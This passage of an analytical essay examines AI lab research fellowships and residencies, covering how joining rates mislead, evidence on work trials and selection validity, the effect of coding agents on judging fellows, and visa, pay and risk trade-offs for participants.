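A program can have a high joining rate because it admits excellent people, teaches them a lot, or lets mentors discover who is good. Only the last reason reflects the trial's effect as a screening device.

How a lab selects participants can greatly change the rate by itself. In the earlier worked example, mentors approved 48% of participants when the lab interviewed applicants first. If the lab had put every applicant through the trial, equally accurate mentors would have approved only 29%.

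Hehir attributed most of the Residency's success rate to thorough interviews and to the time OpenAI spends matching each resident to a suitable team before they arrive. An older NACE comparison also shows that offer rates depend on who enters. Employers made offers to nearly 90% of returning interns, against 43.5% of the rest. The returning interns had more practice, but employers had also already chosen to have them back.

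Entry to the independent fellowships has become much harder. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Because of this tighter selection, MATS alumni would probably do better now than four years ago even if the program taught them nothing.

But selection can't explain everything. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications with the ratings mentors later gave, in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. Differences in the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Much of what mentors thought of a fellow therefore wasn't predictable from the application, although some of the unexplained variation will be due to luck or differences between mentors.

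There is reasonable evidence that participants learn things that help them get hired. In the 2024 MATS survey, nearly half of the alumni who had got past the first round of interviews for a job said the program had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 38% said it had helped by giving them credentials that employers could recognize, and 8% said it hadn't helped. Alumni gave similar reasons in a later MATS survey of 123 people, where 32 mentioned skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

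The mentor's reference comes closest of these to the effect of a trial, because it passes on what someone learned by watching the fellow work. With a stronger résumé, the fellow may instead be benefiting from the selection process, because an employer may be impressed by a selective program's name without knowing what the fellow did there. MATS warns that alumni chose whether to answer, that those who did were probably more successful than average, and that their opinions are no substitute for a controlled comparison. People are also bad at knowing why an employer hired them.

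### Who would have got a job anyway?

A program's effect depends on what its participants would have done without it. Andrin said he would probably have stayed in finance or gone into academic mathematics if he hadn't joined the Residency. OpenAI admits people like him because they would struggle in its normal interviews, so it probably wouldn't have hired many of its residents directly at the time. But OpenAI chose Andrin to speak to prospective applicants, so his case may not be typical, and some residents might have taught themselves machine learning and applied a year or two later.

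The answer is less obvious for Anthropic's fellows. The program is open to newcomers, but it also attracts people who have already done safety research, some of whom could have applied for a staff job. The program may even have changed how they apply, since a strong researcher who knows that Alignment Science has hired mostly through such programs has good reason to apply for the fellowship, even if they might have got a staff job directly. When Anthropic hires a fellow it would have hired anyway, the fellowship's joining rate goes up but Anthropic gains no one extra.

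MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 program what they might have done instead, and allowed more than one answer. Twenty-four percent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment. So at least some would have tried to enter the field anyway, though more slowly and with less help. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, thinks the right comparison is a world in which junior researchers apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. In that world, he argues, safety organizations would struggle to grow even if they had more money.

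That seems right if every such program disappeared at once. Losing a single lab's program would have a smaller effect, because the others would still exist. If Anthropic closed its fellowship, many of the people who would have applied could go to MATS or Astra instead, perhaps work with the same Anthropic mentor, and then apply for a job. Anthropic would lose some control over who got in, but it would still hire some of the same people.

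Participation can also make someone less employable in some respects. One respondent to the 2024 survey thought they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job, where the technical problems were harder. A fair comparison has to include what people would have learned elsewhere over the same months.

The lab's gain from a hire also depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise have filled the job. Suppose Anthropic hires a fellow who would never have entered AI safety without the fellowship. Anthropic gains a researcher if the job would have stayed empty. If another applicant who was nearly as good would have taken it, Anthropic gains only the difference between the two, even though the fellowship changed the fellow's career.

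### Two programs with the same rate

This invented example shows how little we can learn from a joining rate. Two labs each take 100 participants and make offers to 40, all of whom accept. One lab's program is for experienced researchers, most of whom have already published on AI safety, while the other's is for newcomers such as physicists and software engineers. Suppose we also knew what each lab would have decided if the same people had applied for staff jobs and gone through only the normal interviews.

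| | Experienced researchers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 100 |
| Joined after the program | 40 | 40 |
| Lab would have hired them anyway | 34 | 8 |
| Joined because they learned enough during the program | 2 | 20 |
| Joined because a mentor saw ability that interviews miss | 4 | 12 |
| Lab would have hired them, but a mentor advised against it | 16 | 2 |

Both programs have a joining rate of 40%. Without its program, the lab with the experienced researchers would have hired 50 of them. It hired 34 of those 50 through the program and rejected the other 16 after watching them work. The program therefore reduced its total hiring by ten, from 50 to 40. The other lab would have hired only ten of the newcomers without its program, so the program added 30 hires.

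The 40% rate alone doesn't distinguish these programs, and it isn't clear which is more useful. The program for newcomers did far more to bring people into the field, mostly through teaching, but the program for experienced researchers may have been better at screening. It changed the lab's decision about 20 people, 16 of whom the lab would otherwise have hired. If the mentors were right about those 16, the program's main benefit was avoiding those hires. The joining rate doesn't measure that benefit, and a lab trying to maximize the rate would have a reason to hire all 16.

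The mentors might also have been wrong. If most of the 16 would have made good researchers, the trial did harm, but the joining rate would still be 40%.

### What data would settle it

For each cohort and research track, the labs could publish how many people started, finished, wanted a job at the lab, received an offer and joined within a fixed time, such as a year after the program ended. They could also report how many good participants got no offer because there was no vacancy. These figures would make the rates comparable but wouldn't show what the programs caused.

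To measure a program's effect, the labs would need to follow the applicants they turned away. The fairest comparison is between applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out, since they should be similar in most other respects. MATS is well placed to try this. For its summer 2026 program, MATS (2026) made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants and put about 63 more on a waiting list. If waitlisted applicants who never got a place were almost as likely to be working in safety two years later as the lowest-ranked participants, the program probably made little difference to whether people near the cutoff went into safety work.

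Comparing participants with rejected applicants can mislead. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants said they had applied before. Many rejected applicants evidently try again, and some get in. A study has to keep those who later get in in the comparison group, or the group will lose its most determined members. Applicants just below a cut-off are also not always weaker than those above it. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 applicants who missed the normal threshold but reached the final stage because of their coding scores. Mentors wanted five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had got through in the usual way.

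A lottery would avoid most of these problems. MATS says that ranking the best applicants precisely is largely guesswork, so a program would lose little by choosing at random among applicants it can't tell apart. If a lab admitted 50 of 100 borderline applicants by lottery, and eventually hired 20 of those 50 and ten of the others, the program would have raised their chance of a job by an estimated 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 38 points. That estimate is imprecise, but it is much better than anything available now and would become more precise with each cohort. It would be less informative about the strongest applicants, whom the lab would admit without a lottery.

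To separate learning from screening, a lab could give participants its normal staff interviews at the start and end of the program, without showing mentors the results. Someone who fails at the start and passes at the end has probably learned something, though practice at interviews also helps. If someone fails both times but their mentor still wants to hire them, the trial may have revealed ability that the interviews missed. To find out, the lab would have to hire some of these people and see how they did.

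Retention is easier to measure but has the same problem as the joining rate. NACE's *Internship Program Retention Rates Underscore Long-Term ROI* reports that fewer than half of employees with no internship experience stay with their employer for a year, a lower share than among former interns. But interns who disliked the company could leave before becoming employees, so those who joined were likely to stay longer even if the internship taught them and their employer nothing else.

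Kidd says he would prefer an independent analysis of such programs to one by the people who run or fund them, but doubts it would be easy to find a team with enough expertise in AI safety. Anthropic could answer part of the question without such a team by comparing the number of fellows it hired with the number of applicants it rejected for the fellowship and later hired through its normal process.

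## Does longer observation pick better researchers?

No AI lab appears to have published data on how well its mentors' verdicts predicted its hires' later performance. Most evidence on choosing between interviews, tests and trials comes from other occupations, and it only modestly supports long trials.

### What predicts job performance

Psychologists who study hiring rate a selection method by its predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores at selection and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarized 85 years of research on 19 methods. Work samples, in which applicants do a piece of the job, had the highest validity, at 0.54. Structured interviews, which use set questions and scoring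 rules, had a validity of 0.51, compared with 0.38 for unstructured interviews.

The job tryout is the closest match in their review to a lab's trial. The employer hires people with minimal screening, watches them work for six to eight months, and dismisses those who don't reach a set standard. Its validity was 0.44, so it predicted performance slightly less well than a structured interview. Adding a tryout to an intelligence test gave a combined validity of 0.58, while adding a structured interview gave 0.63.

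Many of these figures are now in dispute. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021) that psychologists had for decades overestimated the validity of many selection methods. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lists the old and new estimates side by side.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
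|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Intelligence test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | None |
| Reference check | 0.26 | None |

Structured interviews have the best of the revised figures, but they still often rank the weaker worker higher. If an employer compared two randomly chosen applicants, the one who did better in a structured interview would be the better worker about 64% of the time (assuming scores and performance both follow a normal distribution). For an unstructured interview it would be about 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

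### Why the estimates fell

An employer can only measure the job performance of people it hired. If it hired the people who interviewed best, their interview scores lie close together, and the correlation between score and performance shrinks. Statisticians call this range restriction. In a study of only professional basketball players, height would likewise seem to matter little. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward to estimate how well interview scores would predict performance among everyone who applied.

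Reviewers need to know how widely scores vary among applicants and among employees to get the size of the adjustment right, but few studies report both. Earlier reviews took the adjustment from those few studies and applied it to all the rest. But Sackett and colleagues point out that in about 80% of studies, researchers tested existing employees, whom the company had hired on some other basis. Those employees' scores vary almost as much as applicants' do, so the right adjustment is usually under 10%. The 1998 figures for interviews and intelligence tests included adjustments of around 40%.

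For structured interviews, the raw correlation behind the 1998 figure was 0.28. Adjusting for inconsistency in supervisors' performance ratings raised it to 0.37, and adjusting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues kept the first adjustment, dropped most of the second, and added a newer set of studies to reach 0.42. The estimate for work samples fell instead because a newer collection of 54 studies found weaker results.

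Some psychologists think the revision goes too far. They argue that making no adjustment is also a mistake, and that averaging across all jobs hides how well intelligence tests predict performance in complex ones.

The revised list leaves out job tryouts. Their 1998 figure of 0.44 was never adjusted for range restriction, so this criticism doesn't affect it, and it would be the highest of the revised figures. That is weak support for tryouts, because the figure comes from a 1984 review and newer data might lower it, as happened with work samples. Studies also usually measured performance by supervisors' ratings. If the same supervisor judged the tryout and gave the later rating, the two would agree partly because people tend to stick to their opinions.

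Range restriction also makes it hard for a lab to judge its interviews from its own records. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to unpublished figures cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a forum post. If a lab's interviews had a true validity of 0.42 and it admitted only the top 3% by interview score, the correlation between score and performance among those admitted would be 0.16. The interviews would have removed most of the weaker applicants, but someone looking only at the fellows might conclude that the interviews were nearly worthless and that only the trial was informative. The same effect may help explain why MATS applications predicted mentors' ratings so weakly.

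### How little of this concerns scientists

Schmidt and Hunter say their conclusions apply mainly to the middle 62% of American jobs by complexity, such as skilled manual work and mid-level office jobs. An AI safety researcher's job is well outside that range.

*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) is one of the few studies of scientists. It followed 280 students who began biomedical doctorates at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010 and counted their first-author papers. Test scores, grades, months of earlier research experience and the average score from about five half-hour faculty interviews didn't predict the number of papers, but the ratings that came with letters of recommendation did. Students with the best ratings, mostly from people who had supervised their research, published an average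 of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with about 1.1 for those with the weakest. *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that test scores and most other standard measures didn't predict research output at Vanderbilt University.

This is encouraging for trials, because it suggests that someone who has watched a person do research knows things an interviewer can't learn in half an hour. But the North Carolina study included only students who got in and chose to attend, so interviews may work better than they appear to. It also didn't compare long observation with short, so a supervisor's opinion might be nearly as good after two months as after two years.

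Economists who study teachers have made a stronger case for longer observation. In *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information*, Staiger and Rockoff (2010) argued that schools can identify better teachers only from their performance on the job. They recommended watching new teachers for the first few years and keeping only the best. Later research in Washington, D.C., found that grades and a mock lesson do predict how effective a teacher will be, so selection before hiring may work better than they thought. Their recommendation also involves years of observation, with a new set of pupils' test scores each year, whereas a lab fellow has four months and usually one project.

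### Open Philanthropy's three-month trial

The best public account of an extended work trial in a related field comes from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that funds AI safety among other causes. In 2018 it was recruiting generalist research analysts for work such as evaluating its past grants and examining the assumptions behind its choice of causes. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a résumé screen, three remote work tests and usually an interview. Open Philanthropy then invited 17 people to a paid three-month trial in person, and 12 took part. It hired four of them, and it hired another applicant without a trial because they had done so well on the work tests.

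Nearly all 12 worked on the same large project, an evaluation of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare program, and each had at least one other project that suited their own specialty. Even so, in most cases the organization didn't feel it could judge well who would suit the job until about two months in. Muehlhauser doubted that it could judge even most late-stage candidates well in much less than four to six weeks.

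He gave two reasons. First, much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy, so it had no finished examples to show people and was still working out what good results looked like. Second, good work tests were hard to design. The tests it borrowed from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over several years, seemed fairer and more reliable but less relevant to the job. A new test that simulated evaluating a grant was closer to the job but may have favored people who already knew certain ideas. Anthropic's entry tests involve a similar trade-off.

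The trial was more stressful than its organizers had realized, partly because participants weren't sure how Open Philanthropy would judge them. Open Philanthropy decided not to run another program of that size. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky (2019) said it would probably try out far fewer people each year and customize each trial to the person.

Safety research is also open-ended, so the two-month figure is a useful warning for labs. Anthropic's former checkpoint came at about two months, which was just about late enough, judging by Open Philanthropy's experience. But a lab mentor should often be able to judge sooner, because they usually know the problem well, having proposed it, and can show the fellow many published papers as examples of finished work. One-to-one mentoring also avoids some of the trouble Open Philanthropy had running 12 trials at once, and is closer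 to the customized version it chose afterwards. However, mentors whose fellows all work on different projects can't compare the fellows as directly.

Open Philanthropy wanted people who could do the job right away. Muehlhauser suspected that several of those it turned down could excel there later, so the process may have produced false negatives. There doesn't appear to be any public comparison of how the five people it hired turned out, and because only one was hired without a trial, a comparison would provide little evidence about whether the trial helped.

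### Three months or four weeks?

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. They came from AI safety organizations, including labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Teichman described his write-up as a synthesis of impressions and didn't report how many people held each view, so it is better evidence of what employers want than of how many want it.

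Some interviewees said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used only for hiring, which they thought would let them screen four to five times as many people. That estimate seems a little high, since replacing 12-week trials with four-week ones would only triple the number of people screened in the same time. They must have been counting some other saving or comparing with a longer program, such as Anthropic's.

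Employers who want longer trials are trying to find out whether someone can work alone, which matters a great deal to them because they lack senior people to supervise new staff. A four-week trial can't test this well. In OpenAI's Residency, even a three-month trial would end around the time the resident starts to work more independently of the mentor.

Those who want less time are trying to see more people, which can be worth a surprising loss of accuracy. Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for the benefit of a selection method, compared with hiring at random:

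gain per hire = validity × spread of performance × average selection score of those hired

The spread is one standard deviation of output, which they estimate at 48% of average output for professional and managerial jobs. The selection score is also measured in standard deviations, and it rises as the employer becomes choosier.

Suppose a lab can fund either 20 people for 16 weeks each or 80 people for four weeks each, and will hire eight either way. With the longer trial, it hires the top 40%, whose average score is 0.97 standard deviations above the mean. If that trial has the validity of a job tryout, 0.44, the lab gains about 20% in output per hire. With the shorter trial, it hires the top 10%, whose average score is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a validity of only 0.24 would produce the same gain per hire.

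The calculation makes the short trial look better than it is, though. If the lab had already picked the 20 most promising applicants, the extra 60 would be weaker on average. Each of the 80 needs a project and time to get set up, which takes up a larger share of a four-week trial than of a 16-week one. The lab would also get very little research from people who stay for a month, so their work would do little to offset the cost. And Muehlhauser's estimate of four to six weeks suggests that judging open-ended work after four weeks might often mean guessing.

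A lab could use a short trial to decide who gets a long one. Neel Nanda already does something like this at MATS with his five-week online phase. The second stage can then focus on participants' independence, since he has seen how they work.

### How a trial can mislead

One successful project is weak evidence that a fellow is a strong researcher, because luck also affects results. Suppose a strong researcher's project works out 60% of the time and a weak researcher's 40%, and a lab thinks a fellow is equally likely to be either. After one success, the lab should be only 60% confident that the fellow is strong. A second success would raise that to only 69%. A mentor can learn more by judging the fellow's decisions separately from the result, although it is hard to think badly of a decision that worked.

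Mentors also disagree. In studies that Sackett and colleagues reviewed, two people's ratings of the same worker's performance typically correlated at about 0.52 to 0.60, and at only 0.48 in complex jobs. If mentors are no more consistent than that, a fellow's chances depend a good deal on which mentor they get. Averaging two equally well-informed ratings would raise the reliability from 0.48 to about 0.65, by the standard formula for combining raters. So a second mentor who follows the work closely might improve a decision more than an extra month with the first one.

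Research judgment may be especially hard to agree on. To build a test of it for AI models, Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to compare 92 pairs of research proposals. It estimated that a human researcher would agree with the final labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A commenter on *TASTE*, the forum post about the test, asked whether researchers agreed more than chance only after discussing and adjusting their judgments, and the reply was yes. A written proposal shows much less than four months of work does, but a lab that relies on one mentor's opinion of a fellow's ideas is probably relying partly on that mentor's taste.

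The quality of the mentoring affects both the fellow's work and the lab's verdict on the fellow. Hall and colleagues warn that an advisor's funding, management style and own productivity probably influence how much a student publishes. A mentor who replies quickly and catches bad experiments can make an average fellow look excellent, and the lab may then hire that fellow into a team where nobody has time to help. A good fellow with a busy mentor can look lost. The lab could reduce this problem by having the mentor step back for the last month, or by asking how much help the fellow needed as well as what they produced.

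A mentor may also become attached to a trainee. Schmidt and Hunter wrote that, in their experience, supervisors dislike dismissing marginal performers and gradually lower the standard to avoid it, which defeats the purpose of a tryout. A fellowship's fixed end date partly protects against this, but the mentor of a marginal fellow still has to disappoint someone they like. A lab could ask the mentor for a written rating halfway through, before the hiring decision, and have someone else compare it with the final one.

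Experimental evidence suggests that outside information can improve the judgment of people who already know the worker. In *Information and Employee Evaluation*, Rockoff, Staiger and colleagues gave randomly chosen school principals objective estimates of their teachers' performance. Teachers with low estimates then became more likely to leave, and pupils' test scores rose slightly. The principals presumably already had opinions of these teachers, but still learned something from the data. Research has no equivalent of pupils' test scores, but the closest substitute might be to have researchers from another team read the fellow's results without knowing whose they are.

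### When a coding agent does the coding

A few years ago, if a fellow got a complicated experiment running within two weeks, their mentor could be fairly sure they were a good engineer. Now a coding agent might have done most of the work. Some teams at frontier AI companies told MATS Research that their processes had completely changed in three years. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance.

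Engineering skill still shows when fellows work with coding agents, but in different places. MATS Research reports that experienced engineers notice and correct an agent's badly designed code, while junior ones often accept it and build something that someone later has to rewrite. A mentor who checks only whether the experiment ran will miss this difference, but should see much more by reading what the fellow asked the agent to do and what they rejected.

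With less to learn from the coding, a mentor has to pay more attention to how a fellow chooses experiments. But models have become good at that too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model described an experiment in words, and the same separate coding agent wrote the code, ran it on a single graphics processor and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next, until it had used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts went through the same process, at least two on each problem, and the best expert attempt at each problem was the standard to beat.

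They measured how much computing each expert and model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $280 per attempt, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months.

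When a fellow has a well-defined problem and a clear score to improve, a model may therefore be choosing the experiments, and the fellow might be right to let it. To make a hiring decision, the mentor needs to look at how the fellow handles decisions that models still make badly or that someone has to make before a model can start.

A mentor can easily check how a fellow decides whether to believe a result, since a careful fellow will ask for repeat runs even when the first result is the one they wanted. In TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much their results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

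Researchers also have to decide what to measure. Every TasteVal problem came with a reliable score, but safety researchers have no reliable score for whether a model is honest. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems this could be chance. People might struggle too, but no expert tried the problems without the scoring method.

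TasteVal doesn't measure how well someone chooses which problem to work on, so a lab that wants to see whether a fellow can find a good problem has to let them look for one. TasteVal does offer some evidence on originality. None of the 540 official model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

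Coding agents could also make shorter trials more informative. If a fellow can run three times as many experiments in a week, the mentor sees more decisions and one unlucky result matters less. A lab could also turn TasteVal's method into a work test, with candidates choosing the experiments and a standard coding agent running them. At about $9,100 per attempt, the lab could test nearly 14 people for what Anthropic spends on one fellow's stipend and computing. Someone would first have to check whether the scores predict job performance, and the lab would have to decide whether candidates could ask a model which experiment to run next. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let their experts do this, but a permanent researcher would do it every day.

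## Who can take such a trial, and what does it cost them?

A lab can assess only people who are able to take part in its trial, however accurate the trial is. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, OpenAI wants its residents to be in San Francisco and not enrolled at a university, and Google takes only students. Participants are well paid by ordinary standards, but they bear most of the risk that the trial doesn't lead to a job.

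### Visas, enrollment and location

In its March 2026 advertisement, Anthropic said it couldn't currently sponsor visas for fellows. Fellows need their own permission to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada, and must be in that country during the program, though they can work there remotely. The company does sponsor visas for many permanent staff. In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, an advertisement for the kind of job a fellow might hope to get, it promises to make every reasonable effort to get a visa for anyone it offers the job.

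Anthropic hasn't explained the difference. A work visa can take months to arrange, which is a lot of trouble for a four-month project. The sponsor normally has to be the employer, and fellows are probably employed by an outside firm.

OpenAI is more helpful to foreigners. Hehir said in OpenAI's information session that the company could help residents with work authorization as well as relocation. The 2026 advertisement mentions only relocation, so applicants should check whether OpenAI still helps with work authorization. Residents can't be enrolled as students during the residency, and anyone with an academic post has to take a formal leave of absence.

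Google requires applicants to be enrolled as students, which OpenAI forbids. Google's American advertisements prefer students at American universities, while its *Student Researcher, 2026*, which covers London and several other cities, prefers those at universities in Europe, the Middle East or Africa. These advertisements don't mention visas, but Google's *Research Scientist PhD Intern, 2026* (2025), for a separate internship in London, Zürich and Munich, rules out immigration sponsorship.

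### Three applicants

Google's program is closed to a software engineer in Bangalore who has never worked in AI. So is Anthropic's, unless she can get a visa that doesn't depend on an employer. Britain has a few such visas, including one for people endorsed as leaders or potential leaders in their field. OpenAI's Residency is a better prospect for her. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship allows remote work, but its announcement refers applicants to the application form for the eligibility rules.

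She could apply to Anthropic for a permanent job instead, and Anthropic might sponsor her. But it looks for some experience of empirical AI research in applicants for the Alignment Science job, and she has none. So Anthropic will sponsor someone who has already shown they can do the work, but not someone it would need a trial to assess. Moving to America first might not help. The H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, would tie her to the employer that sponsored it, so she couldn't leave that job for a fellowship without a new sponsor.

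Google's program suits a second-year doctoral student in the United States well, since he can return to his degree afterwards. In its pilot, Anthropic was open to fellows with coursework if they could still spend 40 hours a week on research. The current fellowship is also full-time and lasts four months, longer than most summer vacations, so he would probably need his advisor's agreement. He would have to interrupt his degree for OpenAI's program.

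If he is a foreign student, interrupting his studies could be very difficult. An American student visa generally requires him to stay enrolled, but OpenAI doesn't allow that, so it would have to arrange a different visa before he started. Taking a trial gets easier once he graduates, because foreign graduates can usually work for 12 months without a sponsor. He could spend four of those months as an Anthropic fellow, but the government allows only 90 days of unemployment during the 12 months, so he would need to find his next job quickly.

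The third applicant is a parent in Denver with a permanent engineering job. For the Residency, she would have to move her family to San Francisco for six months or be away for three days every week. OpenAI pays toward the move, but start dates depend on when a team has room, which makes arranging schools awkward. Anthropic's fellowship is easier because she could do it from home, though she would miss the mentors' visits to the shared workspace. She would also have to give up her job, unless her employer agreed to hold it open.

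### What employment status changes

Anthropic told applicants to its 2024 pilot that they would "not be officially employed by Anthropic" but would have access to benefits. By August 2025 it was using an outside employer. It has made a similar arrangement for a program unrelated to safety research, whose fellows will be officially employed by the nonprofit CodePath, according to Anthropic's *Claude Corps*. OpenAI's residents have been salaried employees since the first cohort.

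In the United States, this matters most for health insurance, which most people of working age get through a job. OpenAI covers residents and their families. Google gives its American student researchers health, dental and vision insurance, while Anthropic says only that fellows' benefits vary by country. After a job ends, people can usually stay on the employer's plan for up to 18 months by paying the whole premium, which can be over $2,000 a month for a family. In Britain, free National Health Service treatment depends on living there, so a London fellow settled in the country keeps it between jobs.

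Whether someone counts as an employee also affects their tax. The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, generally treats someone as an employee if the payer has the right to control what they do and how they do it. An employee pays 7.65% of their wages toward Social Security and Medicare, and the employer pays the same again. A self-employed person pays both halves. On the pilot's stipend of $2,100 a week for six months, these contributions would have come to about $7,700 for someone self-employed and $4,200 for an employee. A self-employed person also has to set aside income tax, which an employer would deduct from each paycheck. British employers deduct tax and National Insurance in much the same way.

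OpenAI employs residents at will, so either side can end the job at any time, and federal law doesn't require notice when a company dismisses one person. But being employees does give residents some protection, because federal discrimination law covers employees and generally doesn't cover independent contractors. An employee whose contract runs out can also usually claim unemployment benefits, although California pays at most $450 a week, about a tenth of a resident's salary.

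British law is more protective. Employees are entitled to paid holiday and covered by discrimination law from the first day, and are entitled to a week's notice after one month. They can claim unfair dismissal only after two years, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. Under official guidance, a fixed-term contract that ends without renewal counts as a dismissal. A four-month fellow in London would still be unable to claim, but one whose extension took them past six months might be able to, and their employer would then need a fair reason for letting them go.

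### How the pay compares with a permanent job

Participants earn less than permanent safety researchers, but the gap varies a lot. Anthropic advertises its London Alignment Science job at £260,000 to £370,000. The OpenAI range below comes from its posting for *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, a job studying whether people can catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning. The Google range comes from Google DeepMind's posting for *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026).

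| Program | Pay as an annual rate | Permanent safety job | Program pay as a share of the lowest permanent pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellow, US | $200,000 | $350,000 to $500,000 | 57% |
| Anthropic fellow, London | £120,000 | £260,000 to £370,000 | 46% |
| OpenAI resident | $220,000 | $250,000 to $445,000 | 88% |
| Google student researcher (PhD), US | $118,000 to $157,000 | $174,000 to $253,000 | 68% to 90% |

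The gap is probably larger than these figures suggest. All three permanent jobs in the United States come with equity, and Google DeepMind adds a target bonus of 15%. OpenAI lists equity for residents too, but Anthropic mentions only a stipend and benefits for fellows.

Some of the difference is due to experience. Google DeepMind wants three years of it for the permanent job, and OpenAI wants people who have trained or debugged large models. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's cohort for undergraduates and recent graduates, who are also newcomers but get permanent jobs from the start. OpenAI pays them $295,000 a year, about a third more than it pays residents. Over six months the difference is about $38,000, a rough estimate of what a resident gives up by being on trial. This estimate may be too high, because other employers also compete for people who win mathematics and programming contests.

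### What participants risk

Suppose the parent in Denver earns $180,000 a year. Over four months she would earn about $67,000 as an Anthropic fellow, compared with $60,000 in her old job, so she gains $7,000 during the fellowship. If Anthropic then hires her at $350,000, the bottom of its range, she gains another $170,000 in the first year. If it doesn't, and she takes three months to find a job as good as her old one, she loses $45,000 in pay and ends up $38,000 behind. Paying for health insurance could add $6,000 to that loss.

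If we ignore the insurance, she needs about an 18% chance of being hired to break even over that period. Anthropic has hired over 35% of past fellows. If she is a typical fellow, with a 35% chance, she would come out about $37,000 ahead on average.

However, she can take the bet only once, and she has almost a two-in-three chance of losing. A family with a mortgage and few savings may sensibly refuse. Someone with a well-paid partner or a new graduate with no salary to give up can accept more easily. The lab therefore misses some good applicants for reasons unrelated to their research. The calculation also assumes she can get an equally good job after three months, but in a bad year for hiring engineers the search might take much longer.

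### Do other employers see it as a bad sign?

A participant who leaves without an offer may also find it harder to get hired elsewhere. Greenwald (1986), in *Adverse Selection in the Labour Market*, notes that employers know more about their own workers than other firms do. Employers presumably try hardest to keep their good workers, so the people who change jobs will be disproportionately the less able. Other firms then have reason to be wary of anyone looking to move, even an excellent worker. That reason is unusually clear when a lab has watched someone for months and made no offer.

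The invented numbers from the earlier worked example show how strong this effect could be. In that example, 140 strong and 160 weak people entered the trial, and mentors approved 119 of the strong and 24 of the weak. If everyone approved gets a job, 21 strong and 136 weak people are left, so only 13% are strong, compared with 20% of the original applicants. An employer who knew only that someone had finished the trial without an offer should therefore prefer a random applicant who had never taken part.

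But the lab may not have enough jobs. If it can hire only half of the people its mentors approve, 35% of those who leave without an offer are strong. OpenAI's condition about business needs therefore makes leaving without an offer less embarrassing, if other employers know about that condition.

In *Layoffs and Lemons*, Gibbons and Katz (1991) tested a similar idea by comparing American workers laid off by employers who could choose whom to dismiss with workers who lost their jobs because the whole plant closed. The laid-off workers were out of work for longer and earned less in their next job, as one would expect if other employers took a layoff as a sign of low ability.

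The end of Google's student program is more like a plant closing, since everyone has to leave and employers can't infer anything about a person from it. Leaving OpenAI's Residency looks worse because, according to Hehir, most residents' trials succeed. At Anthropic, most fellows haven't joined the company, so a fellow who leaves is in the majority. In general, the larger the share of participants who join, the worse it looks not to be kept. Not getting an offer must be very hard to explain at a law firm that makes offers to 97% of its summer students.

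No public data appears to exist on how labs treat each other's former participants. Still, Anthropic has helped many fellows into safety jobs elsewhere, which would be hard if employers gave much weight to the lack of an offer. Employers may not know about it, because a résumé that lists an Anthropic fellowship and a paper doesn't show whether the fellow got no offer or turned one down. A lab that phones the mentor will probably find out, but will also hear what the fellow was good at.

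### What participants get in return

Labs can fairly reply that they do not treat participants badly. Anthropic's stipend is about three times the median full-time wage in both the United States and Britain, and most people who change careers have to pay for their own training.

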